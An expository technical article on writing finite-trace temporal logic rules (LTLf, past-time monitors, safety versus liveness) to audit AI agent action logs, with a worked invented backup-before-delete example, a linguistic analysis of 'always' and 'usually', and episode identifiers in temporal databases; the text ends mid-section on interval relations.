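# Formal specification of temporal safety properties over AI agent action logs

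## Action logs, episodes and temporal logic

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, for example by querying a database, editing a file or issuing a refund. Most agents leave an action log, which records their tool calls, the results and the messages they wrote. People who build or audit agents want to make claims about that record, such as that the agent always, or usually, checks for a backup before it deletes a folder. Formal specification means writing such a claim in a language with an exact semantics, so that a program can determine from the log whether it is true. Temporal logic is the usual language for claims about the order of events, and computer scientists have applied it to ordinary software since the 1970s.

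The English sentences are ambiguous. "Before" might mean earlier in the same task or at any time in the past month. "Always" might mean for every deletion or for every task. Temporal logic gives "before" an exact meaning, but only after someone has defined the sequence of events.

### Episodes, steps and predicates

A log usually covers many episodes. An episode is one complete recorded run of the agent on one task; papers on agents also call it a "run" or "trajectory". Each episode is an ordered sequence of entries, called steps. Whoever prepares the log decides what a step contains. The examples here use the simplest arrangement, in which a step is one tool call and its result. Some agents issue several calls at once, in which case a step may contain all of them.

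A predicate is a statement that is true or false at a step. The backup claim can be expressed with two predicates, check(x), which is true at a step where a backup check of folder x succeeded, and delete(x), which is true at a step where the agent deleted folder x. The labelling function determines from the raw log which predicates hold at each step. For check(x), it has to read the tool's result as well as the call, because a check that returned an error does not count. Its output for one episode is a trace, which is a finite sequence of steps, each with the set of predicates true at that step. The truth of a formula depends only on the trace, so a deletion that the labelling function missed does not affect any verdict.

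The following invented log, the backup log, has five episodes and 23 steps.

| Episode | Steps in order |
|---|---|
| E1 | check A, check C, delete A |
| E2 | check B, delete B, delete C |
| E3 | read, read, read |
| E4 | delete D, check D |
| E5 | check then delete, for six further folders in turn (12 steps) |

### Temporal logic on traces that end

In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) used two operators from tense logic, the philosophers' logic of past and future, to reason about software. G means "henceforth always" and F means "it will be that". He counted the present as part of the future, so G p implies that p is true now. His main concern was programs such as operating systems, which are not supposed to halt. The older notion of correctness compared a program's input with its final output, so it was of little use for programs that have no final output. Pnueli concentrated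 instead on invariance, where something holds throughout the execution, and eventuality, where one situation, whenever it arises, eventually leads to another.

The linear temporal logic (LTL) that grew out of this work describes infinite sequences. An agent's episode stops. In 2013 De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examined what becomes of the logic if one keeps its syntax and lets the sequence end. The result is finite-trace temporal logic, or LTLf. Its basic temporal operators are "next" and "until", neither of which appears in Pnueli's paper, and F and G are abbreviations. For a trace with steps 1 to n, the definitions are as follows (φ and ψ stand for any formulas):

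- A predicate holds at step i if it belongs to the set for step i. "Not", "and" and "implies" have their ordinary logical meaning.
- X φ ("next") holds at step i if i < n and φ holds at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ holds at every step k with i ≤ k < j.
- F φ is short for true U φ: φ holds at some step from i on.
- G φ is short for ¬F¬φ: φ holds at every step from i to n.

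A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 1.

Pnueli deliberately left out operators for the past, since he could manage without them. For agent rules they are handy, because so many of those rules concern what must already have happened. Geatti and Montanari (2023), in *The Safety Fragment of Temporal Logics on Infinite Sequences*, a set of course slides, give the standard clauses:

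- Y φ ("yesterday") holds at step i if i > 1 and φ holds at step i − 1.
- φ S ψ ("since") holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j ≤ i, and φ holds at every step k with j < k ≤ i.
- O φ ("once") is short for true S φ: φ holds at some step up to and including i.

At the last step of a finite trace, X φ is false whatever φ is, because there is no next step. The formula G F φ also behaves differently on finite traces. On an infinite sequence it means that φ holds infinitely often, but on a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi show, both G F φ and F G φ mean only that φ holds at the last step. So G F check(D) is true of E4 only because E4 ends on a check of D. Anybody who copied the formula from a textbook on operating systems to express "the agent keeps checking" would get a verdict about the final step and might never notice. With an implication in between, as in G(ψ → F φ), the combination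 is still useful on a finite trace. It means that whenever ψ holds, φ holds then or later.

De Giacomo and Vardi also note that LTLf can express exactly the properties of finite ordered sequences that first-order logic can. It therefore cannot express some simple counting properties. For example, no LTLf formula is true of exactly the traces with an even number of steps.

### The backup rule as a formula

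"No deletion without an earlier check of the same folder" becomes

G ∀x (delete(x) → O check(x)).

Whenever the agent deletes a folder x, a successful check of x has occurred at that step or earlier. Geatti and Montanari use the same form, G(g → O r), for the rule that a request precedes each grant of a resource.

The quantifier ∀x is not part of standard LTLf, whose predicates take no arguments. But an episode mentions only finitely many folders, so the formula abbreviates a conjunction with one copy of the rule per folder: G(delete(A) → O check(A)), and the same for B, C and so on. This works because the rule only checks whether folder names are the same. Rules for real tool calls, with many arguments each, need more care. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) extends LTLf with linear arithmetic over data values, including comparisons between values at different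 steps. Monitoring this richer logic is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm settles every case, but the paper identifies classes of formulas for which monitoring is decidable.

One can also write the rule without past operators. For each folder x, it is equivalent to ¬(¬check(x) U (delete(x) ∧ ¬check(x))), which means that no step deletes x unless x has been checked at that step or earlier. More generally, Geatti and Montanari list as a theorem that past operators add no expressive power to LTLf. De Giacomo (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, adds that a logic with only past operators has the same power as LTLf, but that translating between the two takes a lot of computation. The choice therefore depends on convenience and computation. For this rule the past version is better on both counts, and it follows the English sentence nearly word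 for word.

The sentence requires an *earlier* check, but the formula's O operator also includes the present step. If the agent issues a check and a deletion of folder A in parallel, and the log stores both as one step, then O check(A) is true at that step even though neither call came first. The stricter formula G ∀x (delete(x) → Y O check(x)) requires the check to occur at an earlier step. Both formulas give the same result on the backup log, where each step contains one call.

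"Since" becomes useful when a check can go stale. Suppose write(x) is true at steps where the agent changes the contents of folder x. Then

G ∀x (delete(x) → (¬write(x) S check(x)))

requires a check of x with no change to x after it. An episode that checks A, writes to A and then deletes A satisfies the original rule and violates this one. Which of the two an operator meant by "checks for a backup before deleting" is something the English does not settle.

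### Checking the rule in one forward pass

A naive checker would go back through the whole episode at every deletion and search for a check. That is unnecessary. In 2002 Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, written at NASA's Ames Research Center, exploited the fact that the value of a past operator at one step follows from the current step and the value one step back:

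- O φ holds at step i if φ holds at i, or if O φ held at i − 1.
- φ S ψ holds at step i if ψ holds at i, or if φ holds at i and φ S ψ held at i − 1.

Their algorithm takes a past-time formula and generates a program that reads a trace from the beginning, updating the value of every subformula at each step. After optimisation, the program needs to store only one bit per temporal operator. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the trace, but its memory use does not depend on that length.

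The algorithm handles only predicates without arguments, and Havelund and Roşu listed data values as future work. The backup rule needs only a simple extension, which keeps one bit for each folder, initially 0, and sets it to 1 at that folder's first successful check. The bit for x is the current value of O check(x). The table shows this procedure on the two episodes that break the rule.

| Episode and step | Tool call | Bits after the step | Does delete(x) → O check(x) hold for every x? |
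|---|---|---|---|
| E2, step 1 | check B | B = 1, C = 0 | yes, no deletion |
| E2, step 2 | delete B | B = 1, C = 0 | yes, the bit for B is 1 |
| E2, step 3 | delete C | B = 1, C = 0 | no, the bit for C is 0 |
| E4, step 1 | delete D | D = 0 | no, the bit for D is 0 |
| E4, step 2 | check D | D = 1 | yes, no deletion |

E2 fails at its third step. The log contains a successful check of folder C in E1, but the trace of E2 begins at E2's own first step, and "once" covers only steps in that trace. In E4, the agent deletes a folder before checking it. The check at step 2 sets the bit to 1, but G requires the implication to hold at every step, and it has already failed at step 1. A checker that only compared the set of checked folders with the set of deleted folders would have passed E4. E1 and E5 satisfy the rule because the bit for each folder is 1 by the time the agent deletes it. E3 also satisfies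 the rule, in a way discussed separately below.

*Rewriting-based Techniques for Runtime Verification* describes a comparable method for future operators. Its monitors for finite-trace LTL are efficient, but they have to analyse the trace backwards, which makes them unusable in most practical situations. This is hardly an obstacle for a stored log, since the end of each episode is already there, but it means the monitors can't stop a bad deletion before it happens. To prevent one, a guard between the agent and its tools can look up the bit for C before it allows "delete C", and the same few lines of code serve for the later audit.

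Anyone reusing a monitor from elsewhere needs to check how it evaluates "yesterday" at the first step of a trace, where there is no previous step. Geatti and Montanari make Y φ false there. Havelund and Roşu give "previously φ" the value that φ has at the first step itself, as though nothing had changed before monitoring began, because one may start watching a program in the middle of its run. An agent that checks and deletes a folder in parallel in its first step would therefore fail the stricter backup rule under Geatti and Montanari's convention but pass it under Havelund and Roşu's. False is the better choice for logs because an episode has a real beginning.

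### Safety, liveness and runs that have not finished

The backup rule is a safety property. Lamport introduced the distinction between safety and liveness in 1977: a safety property amounts to "something bad never happens", and a liveness property to "something good eventually happens". Geatti and Montanari define a safety property exactly, as a set of infinite sequences where every sequence outside the set has a finite beginning, a *bad prefix*, such that every continuation of it is also outside the set. Nothing that follows a violation can therefore repair it. Alpern and Schneider defined liveness exactly in 1985. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies the property, so no finite observation can refute it. They also proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

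The documentation of Spot, a software library for temporal logic, gives an example of such a mixture. The formula G(press → red U green) means that after somebody presses a button, a red light stays on until a green one comes on. A monitor can detect the red light going out too soon, but it can never detect that the green light has failed to come on, because green might still come on later. The monitor therefore checks only the weaker formula G(press → red W green), where W ("weak until") allows the red light to stay on forever if the green one never comes on.

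These definitions concern infinite sequences, and De Giacomo and Vardi warn that "liveness" is not quite the right word for finite traces. When an episode is over, every formula is simply true or false of it. Every violation is then visible in a finite run, namely the whole episode, and the definition of safety seems to cover everything. The distinction survives if one considers how the episode *could* have continued. Take a different rule, that the agent must check the backup after a deletion:

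G ∀x (delete(x) → F check(x)).

E1 violates this rule because it ends with the deletion of A, but one more step, "check A", would have made E1 satisfy it. E2 violates the original rule as soon as C is deleted unchecked, and no further steps can change that. So the original rule is a safety property and the check-afterwards rule is not, although both are either true or false on every finished episode.

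While a run is in progress, a checker needs three verdicts. A formula is *satisfied* if it will be true however the run continues, including if the run stops immediately, and *violated* if it will be false however the run continues. Otherwise it is *undecided*. On E2, the backup rule is undecided after steps 1 and 2 and violated after step 3. It can't be satisfied while further deletions remain possible, because the next step might delete an unchecked folder. By contrast, the formula F check(D) is undecided until the agent checks D and satisfied from then on. The check-afterwards rule stays undecided throughout the run, because the agent could always run all the outstanding checks, or delete something and stop.

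An undecided verdict of that kind is not much use to an operator. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* adopts a finer scheme, RV-LTL, which splits "undecided" into "currently satisfied" and "currently violated", depending on what the answer would be if the run stopped now. In E4, the check-afterwards rule is currently violated after the first step and currently satisfied after the second.

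The three verdicts also matter for stored logs, since some end before the episode does. If the agent's process crashed or the logging service dropped the last entries, the trace covers only the beginning of the episode. The two-valued semantics would then report a violation for a skipped check that the agent may have run a second later, when the correct verdict is "undecided". A truncated log can still establish a violation of the backup rule, provided the surviving part is complete, but if it shows no violation, the verdict is also "undecided".

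### Rules that never apply

E3 consists of three reads. At each step, delete(x) is false for every x, so the implication delete(x) → O check(x) is true, and so is the whole formula. The agent in E3 therefore satisfied the backup rule without deleting anything. This is *vacuous satisfaction*, in which a rule is satisfied because the situation it governs never arose.

An episode without deletions contains no improper deletion, so the safety property should hold for it. But this verdict is not evidence of careful behaviour. A log made up entirely of episodes like E3 satisfies the rule in every episode, yet it contains no information about what the agent does when it has a folder to delete. Vacuity can also affect part of an episode. E1 checks folder C and never deletes it, so the copy of the rule for C is vacuously satisfied there, while the copy for A is actually tested.

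One might try to repair the formula by adding the condition that a deletion occurs:

G ∀x (delete(x) → O check(x)) ∧ F ∃x delete(x).

The strengthened formula is false on E3, which is in one way worse, because it groups an agent that read three documents with one that deleted an unchecked folder. It is also no longer a safety property, because a run with no deletion so far might still include one later. It is better to leave the rule unchanged and evaluate F ∃x delete(x) separately. E1 and E5 then satisfy the rule and contain a deletion, E2 and E4 violate it, and E3 satisfies it only because it contains no deletion.

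### How far agent research uses temporal logic

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents that run on large language models. Its definitions closely match the ones above. It defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of tool actions, each with the state before it, and a safety property as a temporal logic formula evaluated under the finite-trace semantics of LTLf. It uses "safety property" for any such formula, without requiring a bad prefix. Of the 38 studies included, 13 (34 per cent) are based on temporal logic, more than on any other formal method. Four use automata and graph methods, and another four use theorem proving. Nine have no single formal basis, and in several of these a second language model judges the first.

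That 34 per cent is a little too high. Three of the 13 studies translate English into temporal logic in general and involve no agent that makes plans. Three of the survey's authors screened those papers again in September 2026, and all agreed that they did not meet the survey's criteria. The repeat search also found eleven more papers that the screeners would have included, so the corpus is incomplete.

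In the survey's classification, none of the 13 temporal-logic studies examines a run after it has ended. Ten translate requirements or examine a plan before the agent acts, and three check actions while the agent runs. Six of the 38 studies do examine finished runs. Four of these are benchmarks that score outcomes, and the other two have a language model criticise the result.

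## What the words "always" and "usually" count

A single unchecked deletion violates the backup rule. "The agent usually checks for a backup before deleting" is a weaker claim, and G cannot express it. Testing it requires deciding what counts as a case, then comparing the number of cases in which the agent checked first with the number in which it did not. Philosophers and linguists have argued since the 1970s about what counts as a case in ordinary English sentences.

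### From times to cases

The discussion goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, whose *Adverbs of Quantification* (1975) sorts the relevant adverbs into six groups of near-synonyms. It puts "always" with "invariably" and "without exception", and "usually" with "mostly", "generally" and "almost always". The other four groups contain "often", "sometimes", "seldom" and "never".

Lewis's first guess, which he found too simple, was that "always" and "usually" quantify over times. On this view, "always" followed by a sentence is true if the sentence is true at all times, and "usually" followed by a sentence is true if the sentence is true at most times. But "The fog usually lifts before noon here" is about most days, not most moments, and Lewis asked what it would mean for the fog to lift before noon *at a moment*.

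The same puzzle arises for "the agent checks before deleting" at a step where the agent is only reading a file. It is unclear whether the English sentence is true at that step, but the formula delete(x) → O check(x) is vacuously true there. Most of the problems below come from this difference.

Counting days instead of moments explains only some uses of "always" and "usually". Suppose fog comes on 100 days a year and lifts before noon on 90 of them. "The fog usually lifts before noon" sounds true, even though no fog lifts on most days of the year. Some sentences with these adverbs have nothing to do with time, such as "a quadratic equation usually has two different solutions".

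Lewis proposed that the adverbs quantify over *cases*. Dekker (1996), in *Cases, adverbs, situations and events*, explains the idea with the sentence "Usually, if a Dutchman smells a bargain, he goes for it". Here a case is a pair of a Dutchman and a bargain he smells, and the sentence means that he goes for the bargain in most such pairs. With "always" it would mean every pair, and with "sometimes" at least one. Formally, a case is an assignment of values to the variables in the if-clause, such as x for the Dutchman and y for the bargain. Lewis called the adverb an "unselective" quantifier because it covers all of these variables at once, whereas the selective "most" in "most Dutchmen" covers only one.

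For the backup claim, the if-clause would be "if the agent deletes folder x at step i of episode e". A case is then a triple of an episode, a step and a folder, and the backup log contains ten of them. The proposal also allows other kinds of cases since, as Dekker points out, the items in a case can be of any sort, including events, time intervals and situations. Whoever makes the claim has to say which variables it contains.

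### Restrictor and scope

An if-clause under one of these adverbs has an unusual function. Breul, in *If a man buys a horse, … you have no argument against material implication*, quotes Lewis's conclusion about the word "if" in such clauses: "It has no meaning apart from the adverb it restricts." The clause determines which cases the adverb ranges over, and linguists call it the restrictor. The rest of the sentence, the scope, is what the speaker claims about those cases. Von Fintel (1998) writes one of his examples in Lewis's form as

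(Always: if x is a girl & x gets a chance) (x bungee-jumps).

He adds that the English sentence may omit the adverb. "If a girl gets a chance, she bungee-jumps" has the same form, with an unspoken "always". An instruction to an agent such as "if you delete a folder, check for a backup first" presumably works the same way.

Kratzer extended Lewis's analysis beyond adverbs to if-clauses of all kinds. In *David Lewis and his place in the history of formal semantics*, Kratzer (2021) credits Lewis's paper with inspiring a new view of conditionals, on which if-clauses restrict quantifiers and "if" does not connect two sentences. The sentence "the agent usually checks before deleting" has no "if", but on the most natural reading "before deleting" restricts "usually" in the same way. The restrictor is the set of deletions, and the scope is that a check came first.

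The theory of generalized quantifiers makes this exact by treating a quantifier as a relation between two sets. Let R be the set of things that satisfy the restrictor, S the set of things that satisfy the scope, and |R| the number of things in R. Then:

- "Every R is S" means that R is a subset of S.
- "Some R is S" means that R ∩ S, the set of things in both, is not empty.
- "No R is S" means that R ∩ S is empty.
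- "Most R are S" means that |R ∩ S| > |R − S|, so that more of the R are S than are not.
- "At least 90% of R are S" means that |R ∩ S| ≥ 0.9 × |R|.

The last two are proportional quantifiers because their truth depends on a ratio. *On the grammar and processing of proportional quantifiers* (Hackl, 2009) compares "most" with "more than half", two phrases that the definition above treats as the same.

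All five relations are *conservative*, which means that replacing S with R ∩ S never changes the verdict, so anything in S but not in R is irrelevant. In the backup log, the agent checks folder C in E1 but does not delete it in that episode, so this check does not affect whether most deletions follow a check. Swapping the restrictor and the scope gives a different claim, that most checks come before a deletion of the same folder. This claim has the same score on the backup log, 8 of 10, with C in E1 and D in E4 as the exceptions. An agent that checked a hundred folders and deleted three would score very differently on the two claims.

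### Why "most" needs two sets

"Every R is S" does not need a separate restrictor. It is true exactly when everything in the domain satisfies the material conditional "R implies S", which is true of anything that is not R. This is why the backup rule could correctly use an implication under G and ∀x. "Some R is S" does not need a restrictor either, since it is true exactly when something in the domain satisfies "R and S".

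"Most R are S" cannot be rewritten as "most things satisfy C", where C is some combination of R and S built from "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Any such C is either true of everything that is neither R nor S, or false of all of it. If C is true of these things, adding enough of them to the domain makes "most things satisfy C" true, even if no R is S. If C is false of them, adding enough makes the sentence false, even if every R is S. But adding them does not change whether most R are S. On a log, the added things would be reads, searches and any other steps that have nothing to do with backups.

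Kratzer made the point with a numerical argument, which Breul quotes to attack it. Her example is the sentence "Most of the time, if a man buys a horse ...". Out of a million events, 2,000 are horse sales, and in 1,990 of these the buyer pays by cheque, so the sentence is clearly false. But the material conditional "if it is a horse sale, the buyer pays cash" is false only of the 1,990 cheque sales and true of the other 998,010 events. The sentence would therefore be true if it meant that this conditional holds for most of the million events.

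Breul replies that Kratzer compared the wrong numbers and should have compared the conditional about cash with its relevant alternative, "if a man buys a horse, he pays by cheque". The cheque conditional is true of 999,990 events and the cash conditional of only 998,010, so the sentence about cash correctly comes out false. But both totals include the 998,000 events that are not horse sales. Subtracting these leaves 10 cash sales against 1,990 cheque sales, which is the restricted comparison that Lewis and Kratzer wanted. The method also seems unreliable with more than two alternatives. If 40% of buyers paid cash, 35% paid by cheque and 25% by card, cash would beat each alternative separately even though most buyers don't pay cash.

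"Sometimes" is harder for Breul, as he acknowledges. If all 2,000 buyers pay by cheque, "Sometimes, if a man buys a horse, he pays cash for it" is false, yet the material conditional is true of 998,000 events. His pragmatic explanation is that listeners already know many events are not horse sales, so they assume the speaker means the only informative thing left, that some buyers pay cash. He may well be right about listeners, but a program evaluates only the formula it is given, so a specification has to include the restrictor explicitly.

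Another solution is to change the conditional. *How to unify restrictive and conditional if-clauses* (Huitink 2007) defends Nuel Belnap's analysis, in which a conditional has no truth value when its if-clause is false. A log checker can easily implement this by labeling each step "holds", "fails" or "does not apply". On the backup log, the rule holds at 8 steps, fails at 2 and does not apply at 13. If the checker leaves out the 13, the result is the same as with a restrictor.

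People seem to treat the restrictor as special even for "every", where logic doesn't require it. *Psycholinguistic evidence for restricted quantification* describes experiments in which participants evaluating sentences of the form "every F is G" mentally grouped the Fs, but not the Gs or the things that were both F and G.

### Events and situations

A rival view is that the adverbs quantify over situations or events. Stephen Berman, Henriëtte de Swart and Kai von Fintel developed versions of it. A situation in this sense is a part of a world, such as what goes on in one kitchen during one minute. Theorists disagree about what situations are beyond that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Situations in Natural Language Semantics*, some take them to be structures built from individuals and relations, while others take them to be particular things.

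In a set of class notes, von Fintel (2005) lists the assumptions he took from Kratzer, Berman and Irene Heim. One is that sentences are *persistent*, meaning that a sentence true in a situation is also true in every larger situation that contains it. If a cat falls down in the kitchen, a cat also falls down in the house and in the street. Counting all these situations would count one fall many times, so the theory counts only *minimal* situations, those with no smaller part in which the sentence is true. "Usually, if a cat falls down, it lands on its feet" then means that most minimal situations in which a cat falls down are part of larger ones in which it lands on its feet.

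This suits an action log rather well, since a deletion is an event. But it is hard to say what one minimal situation is, and sometimes there may not be one. Any stretch of rain contains a shorter one, so on some views of time there is no smallest situation in which it rains. Many people judge that "if a cat falls down, it always lands on its feet" implies "every cat who falls down lands on its feet". Dekker shows that this implication would fail if there happened to be no minimal situations of a cat falling, because the first sentence would be vacuously true even though many cats had landed on their backs, which would make the second false.

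Defenders of the view can reply that such a structure of situations is bizarre and that nobody has it in mind. They often appeal to the intuition that if a woman lives with a cat, there is a minimal situation that contains just her living with just that cat. Dekker took up this reply and worked out which formal constraints would make situations behave like Lewis's cases. He concluded that these constraints conflict with the philosophy behind situation semantics, so the two approaches do differ. He thought neither was adequate for the examples where they give different results, and he argued for a combined theory based on events.

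In a log, minimal situations always exist, because each episode has finitely many steps. But their boundaries depend on how the developers built the tools and the logging. Suppose one call deletes a folder with forty subfolders, none of which the agent had checked. This could count as one improper deletion, as forty, or as forty-one if the parent folder is included. Other tools might need two calls for a single deletion, a request and a confirmation. A labelling function has to specify how to count these cases, because neither theory of adverbs does.

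Counting Lewis's cases raises what linguists call the proportion problem. Barker's *Presuppositions for proportional quantifiers* discusses it using sentences that begin "Usually, if a woman owns a dog". Suppose nine women each own one dog and never walk it, while a tenth owns twenty dogs and walks them all. If each case is a pair of a woman and a dog, the owner walks the dog in 20 of 29 cases, so "usually, if a woman owns a dog, she walks it" is true. If each case is a woman, the sentence is false, because only one in ten walks her dogs. Barker gives a pragmatic account that uses the context of use to predict which of these readings are available.

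One episode can contain several deletions, just as one of the women can own several dogs. E5 contains six of the ten deletions in the backup log.

### How speakers use the words

Theories on both sides assume that "always" corresponds to "every" and "usually" to "most". Lewis seems to have relied on his own intuitions for this, and the first experimental test came 45 years later. In *Lexicalization of quantificational forces in adverbial and determiner domains*, Alstott and Jasbi (2020) recruited 200 people online and told them about Bill, a student with a 100-day summer vacation. Half read sentences with adverbs, such as "Bill mostly biked home from work", and half read sentences with words like "most" and "some". For each sentence, participants used a slider to estimate on how many of the 100 days the event had happened.

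A cluster analysis of the answers produced four groups, where Lewis's classification had six. "Always" was grouped with "every", "each" and "all". "Usually" and "most" were together in a group that also included "mostly", "often", "many" and "frequently". The data were noisy, and Alstott and Jasbi suspect that the noise hid some finer distinctions. They excluded 88 of the 200 participants, 82 of them for placing a sentence with "every" or "always" in the lower half of the scale, or one with "no" or "never" in the upper half. Because these sentences served as the attention check, the grouping of "always" with "every" is weak evidence. The results also don't justify defining "usually" as a precise percentage.

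In a later study, *Scalar implicature in adverbial vs. nominal quantifiers*, Alstott showed people a two-week calendar with the colour of a character's shirt on each day. They rated from 0 to 100 how naturally a sentence such as "Harper usually wore an orange shirt" described it. In the first experiment, 171 of the 200 recruits passed a practice check, and each person saw either only adverbs or only phrases like "on most days". People rated "always" and "every" equally natural when the character wore the colour on all 14 days. The ratings for "usually" and "most" differed significantly at only one of the 15 possible counts, 14 out of 14, where "usually" scored about 22 points higher.

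When someone says "most", listeners infer that "every" would have been false, because the speaker could have said "every". Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature, and it seems to be weaker with "usually". It is best left out of a specification, because an agent that checks before every deletion should not fail a requirement that it usually checks.

In the second experiment, with 180 usable participants out of 200, everyone saw both kinds of sentence. The gap at 14 out of 14 shrank to about 6 points and was only marginally significant, because the ratings for "most" rose while those for "usually" hardly moved. Alstott suggests that the domain explains this. "On most days" specifies days as the unit to count, whereas "usually" leaves the unit open, so some people who saw only adverbs may have counted moments or imagined a general habit beyond the two weeks. On her account, people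 who also saw sentences about days counted days. She did not test this explanation directly, but proposed an experiment that would give both kinds of sentence an equally explicit domain. If she is right, people can disagree about whether something "usually" happens even when they agree on what the word means and what happened each day.

### Four counts on the backup log

An agent log has more kinds of units to count than a calendar does. This affects claims such as "the agent usually checks before deleting." In the backup log, the agent failed to check twice, when it deleted C in E2 and D in E4.

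| Restrictor (what is counted) | Scope (what must hold) | Result | Share | Vacuous successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | delete(x) → O check(x) for every x | 21 of 23 | 91% | 13 |
| Deletions | a check of that folder came first | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0 |
| Episodes | the trace satisfies the backup rule | 3 of 5 | 60% | 1 |
| Episodes with a deletion | the trace satisfies the backup rule | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 |

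If "usually" means "more than half", the claim is true on the first three counts and false on the fourth, because two of four is exactly half. If it means "at least 90%", the claim is true only for steps.

Counting steps repeats the horse-sale mistake. Thirteen of the 21 successes are steps without a deletion, and excluding them leaves 8 successes in 10 deletions. If the agent had read a file each time instead of running a check, none of its ten deletions would have followed a check. The rule would still hold at 13 of 23 steps, or 57%, so the agent would still "usually" comply. Adding reads also raises the share without changing any deletion. With 77 more reads in the original log, the rule would hold at 98 of 100 steps.

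In the count of episodes, the one vacuous success, E3, raises the result from 2 of 4 to 3 of 5, which turns a failure into a pass. A test suite with many tasks that never require a deletion would have the same effect on a larger scale.

That leaves counting deletions or episodes with a deletion, and neither count includes vacuous successes. The two results differ mainly because of E5. Without it, the agent checked before 2 of 4 deletions and followed the rule in 1 of 3 episodes with a deletion. The episode count is also stricter because it applies the backup rule to the whole episode, so E2 fails because of folder C even though the agent properly checked folder B. Averaging the share of checked deletions in each of these episodes, including E5, is less strict and gives another figure, 62.5%.

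The right count depends on what the claim is for. Someone worried about lost folders will want to count deletions, because each unchecked one puts a folder at risk. Someone who wants to know how often the agent gets through a task without an improper deletion should count episodes. Like the deletion count, some measures in process mining, the analysis of event logs from business systems, include only events that trigger a rule. The six deletions in E5 may all result from one decision by the agent, which matters for sampling error when generalising from the log to future runs.

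"Always" is false whether we count deletions, steps, episodes, or only episodes that contain a deletion, because a single unchecked deletion produces a failure in each count. If there were no unchecked deletions, "always" would be true in all four. People who write only "always" rules therefore never have to choose a unit, and they may not notice the choice until they relax a rule to "usually". They also then need more than LTLf, since no LTLf formula can compare two counts that grow without limit. A formula can still decide each case, but the counting has to happen outside it, unless one extends the logic with something like Rabinovich's "usually" operator.

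If a log contains no deletions, the agent scores 100% if we count steps or episodes, but 0 of 0 if we count deletions. Whether 0 of 0 satisfies the property depends on the wording of the definition. "Most" requires 0 > 0, which is false, while "at least 90%" requires 0 ≥ 0, which is true. A checker should report "0 of 0" in this case, without a percentage.

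## Why a logged episode is not a time interval

The episode and deletion counts for the backup log depend on its first column, which assigns every step to an episode. Timestamps can't always replace such a column, even though each episode occupies some stretch of time. In the 1990s Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch worked through a case where they can't, in *Time, Tense and Aspect in Natural Language Database Interfaces*. Their system translates English questions about the past into a formal language called TOP, and then into database queries.

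In their example, an engineer named J. Adams starts inspecting the aircraft BA737 at 11 pm on 1 January 1995 and stops at 4 am without finishing. On 1 October Adams inspects the same aircraft from 9 am to 1 pm and again from 2 pm to 4 pm, and completes the inspection. If somebody later asks the database whether Adams inspected BA737 on 1 October, the answer should be yes.

### One aircraft, two inspections

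The database stores the longest unbroken periods during which Adams was inspecting BA737, and there are three of them. TOP treats the predicate inspecting(ja, ba737) as *homogeneous*, meaning that if it is true of a period, it is true of every shorter period inside it. That is right for "was inspecting", because an engineer who was inspecting from 9 am to 1 pm was also inspecting from 10 to 11. But "inspected" implies that the engineer finished, so TOP has an operator called Culm for verbs of this kind. Culm[inspecting(ja, ba737)] is true of a period e if e runs from the start of the earliest inspecting period to the end of the latest one, and the inspection is complete at the end of e.

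The question about 1 October then becomes

At[1/10/95, Past[e, Culm[inspecting(ja, ba737)]]]

with the day before the month. The operators apply from the outside inwards:

- At restricts the event to a window, here 1 October.
- Past removes any part of the window later than the moment of asking. If somebody asks after 1 October, this changes nothing.
- Culm determines e. The earliest inspecting period starts at 11 pm on 1 January and the latest ends at 4 pm on 1 October, so e lasts nine months.

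A period of nine months does not fit into one day, so the answer comes out as no. (This follows from the definitions. The prototype generated queries, but its developers had not yet connected it to a database that could run them.)

Their solution is to give the predicate one more argument, an episode identifier:

At[1/10/95, Past[e, Culm[inspecting(ep, ja, ba737)]]]

The formula is now true if some value of ep makes it true, and Culm considers only the periods that belong to that value.

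| Value of ep | Inspecting periods | e | Complete at the end of e? | Within 1 October? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ep1 | 11 pm on 1 January to 4 am on 2 January | the same period | no | no |
| ep2 | 9 am to 1 pm and 2 pm to 4 pm on 1 October | 9 am to 4 pm on 1 October | yes | yes |

The second inspection meets both conditions, so the answer is yes.

The answer to "Did Adams inspect BA737 between 2 pm and 5 pm?" should be no, because that inspection began at 9 am. Treating each unbroken period as a separate inspection would have been simpler, but it makes the answer yes, because the period from 2 pm to 4 pm ends with a completed inspection. For the same reason, it gives the right answer to the previous question.

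The length of a gap does not determine which periods of work belong together. In *A Principled Framework for Constructing Natural Language Interfaces to Temporal Databases*, Androutsopoulos (1996) describes an engineer who works on the same engine during five separate periods. The first two, 24 days apart, belong to one repair. In the third, the engineer starts to repair a different fault but abandons the work. The last two belong to another repair, with a two-hour break between them. A three-month cut-off would group these periods correctly because about a year passes between repairs, but it would fail if the engineer started on a second fault while waiting for a part to fix the first.

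So the identifier is extra information that someone has to record when the work happens. Androutsopoulos describes such identifiers as a step towards formalisms that treat occurrences as objects, just as they treat engineers and engines. In an action log, the identifier is the run identifier that the logging software attaches to each entry.

### Questions that do need intervals

Many questions about a log involve stretches of time. For example, an auditor may want to know whether the agent deleted anything during a twenty-minute backup job. James Allen provided the vocabulary for such questions in 1983 by listing the possible relations between two time intervals.

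Two time intervals can be related in thirteen ways. The second interval can start before the first one starts, exactly at its start, inside it, exactly at its end, or after it. The end of the second interval has the same five options but can't come before its own start, which leaves 15 combinations. In two of these, the second interval would start and end at the same moment and so have no length. The remaining thirteen are equality and six relations with their inverses.

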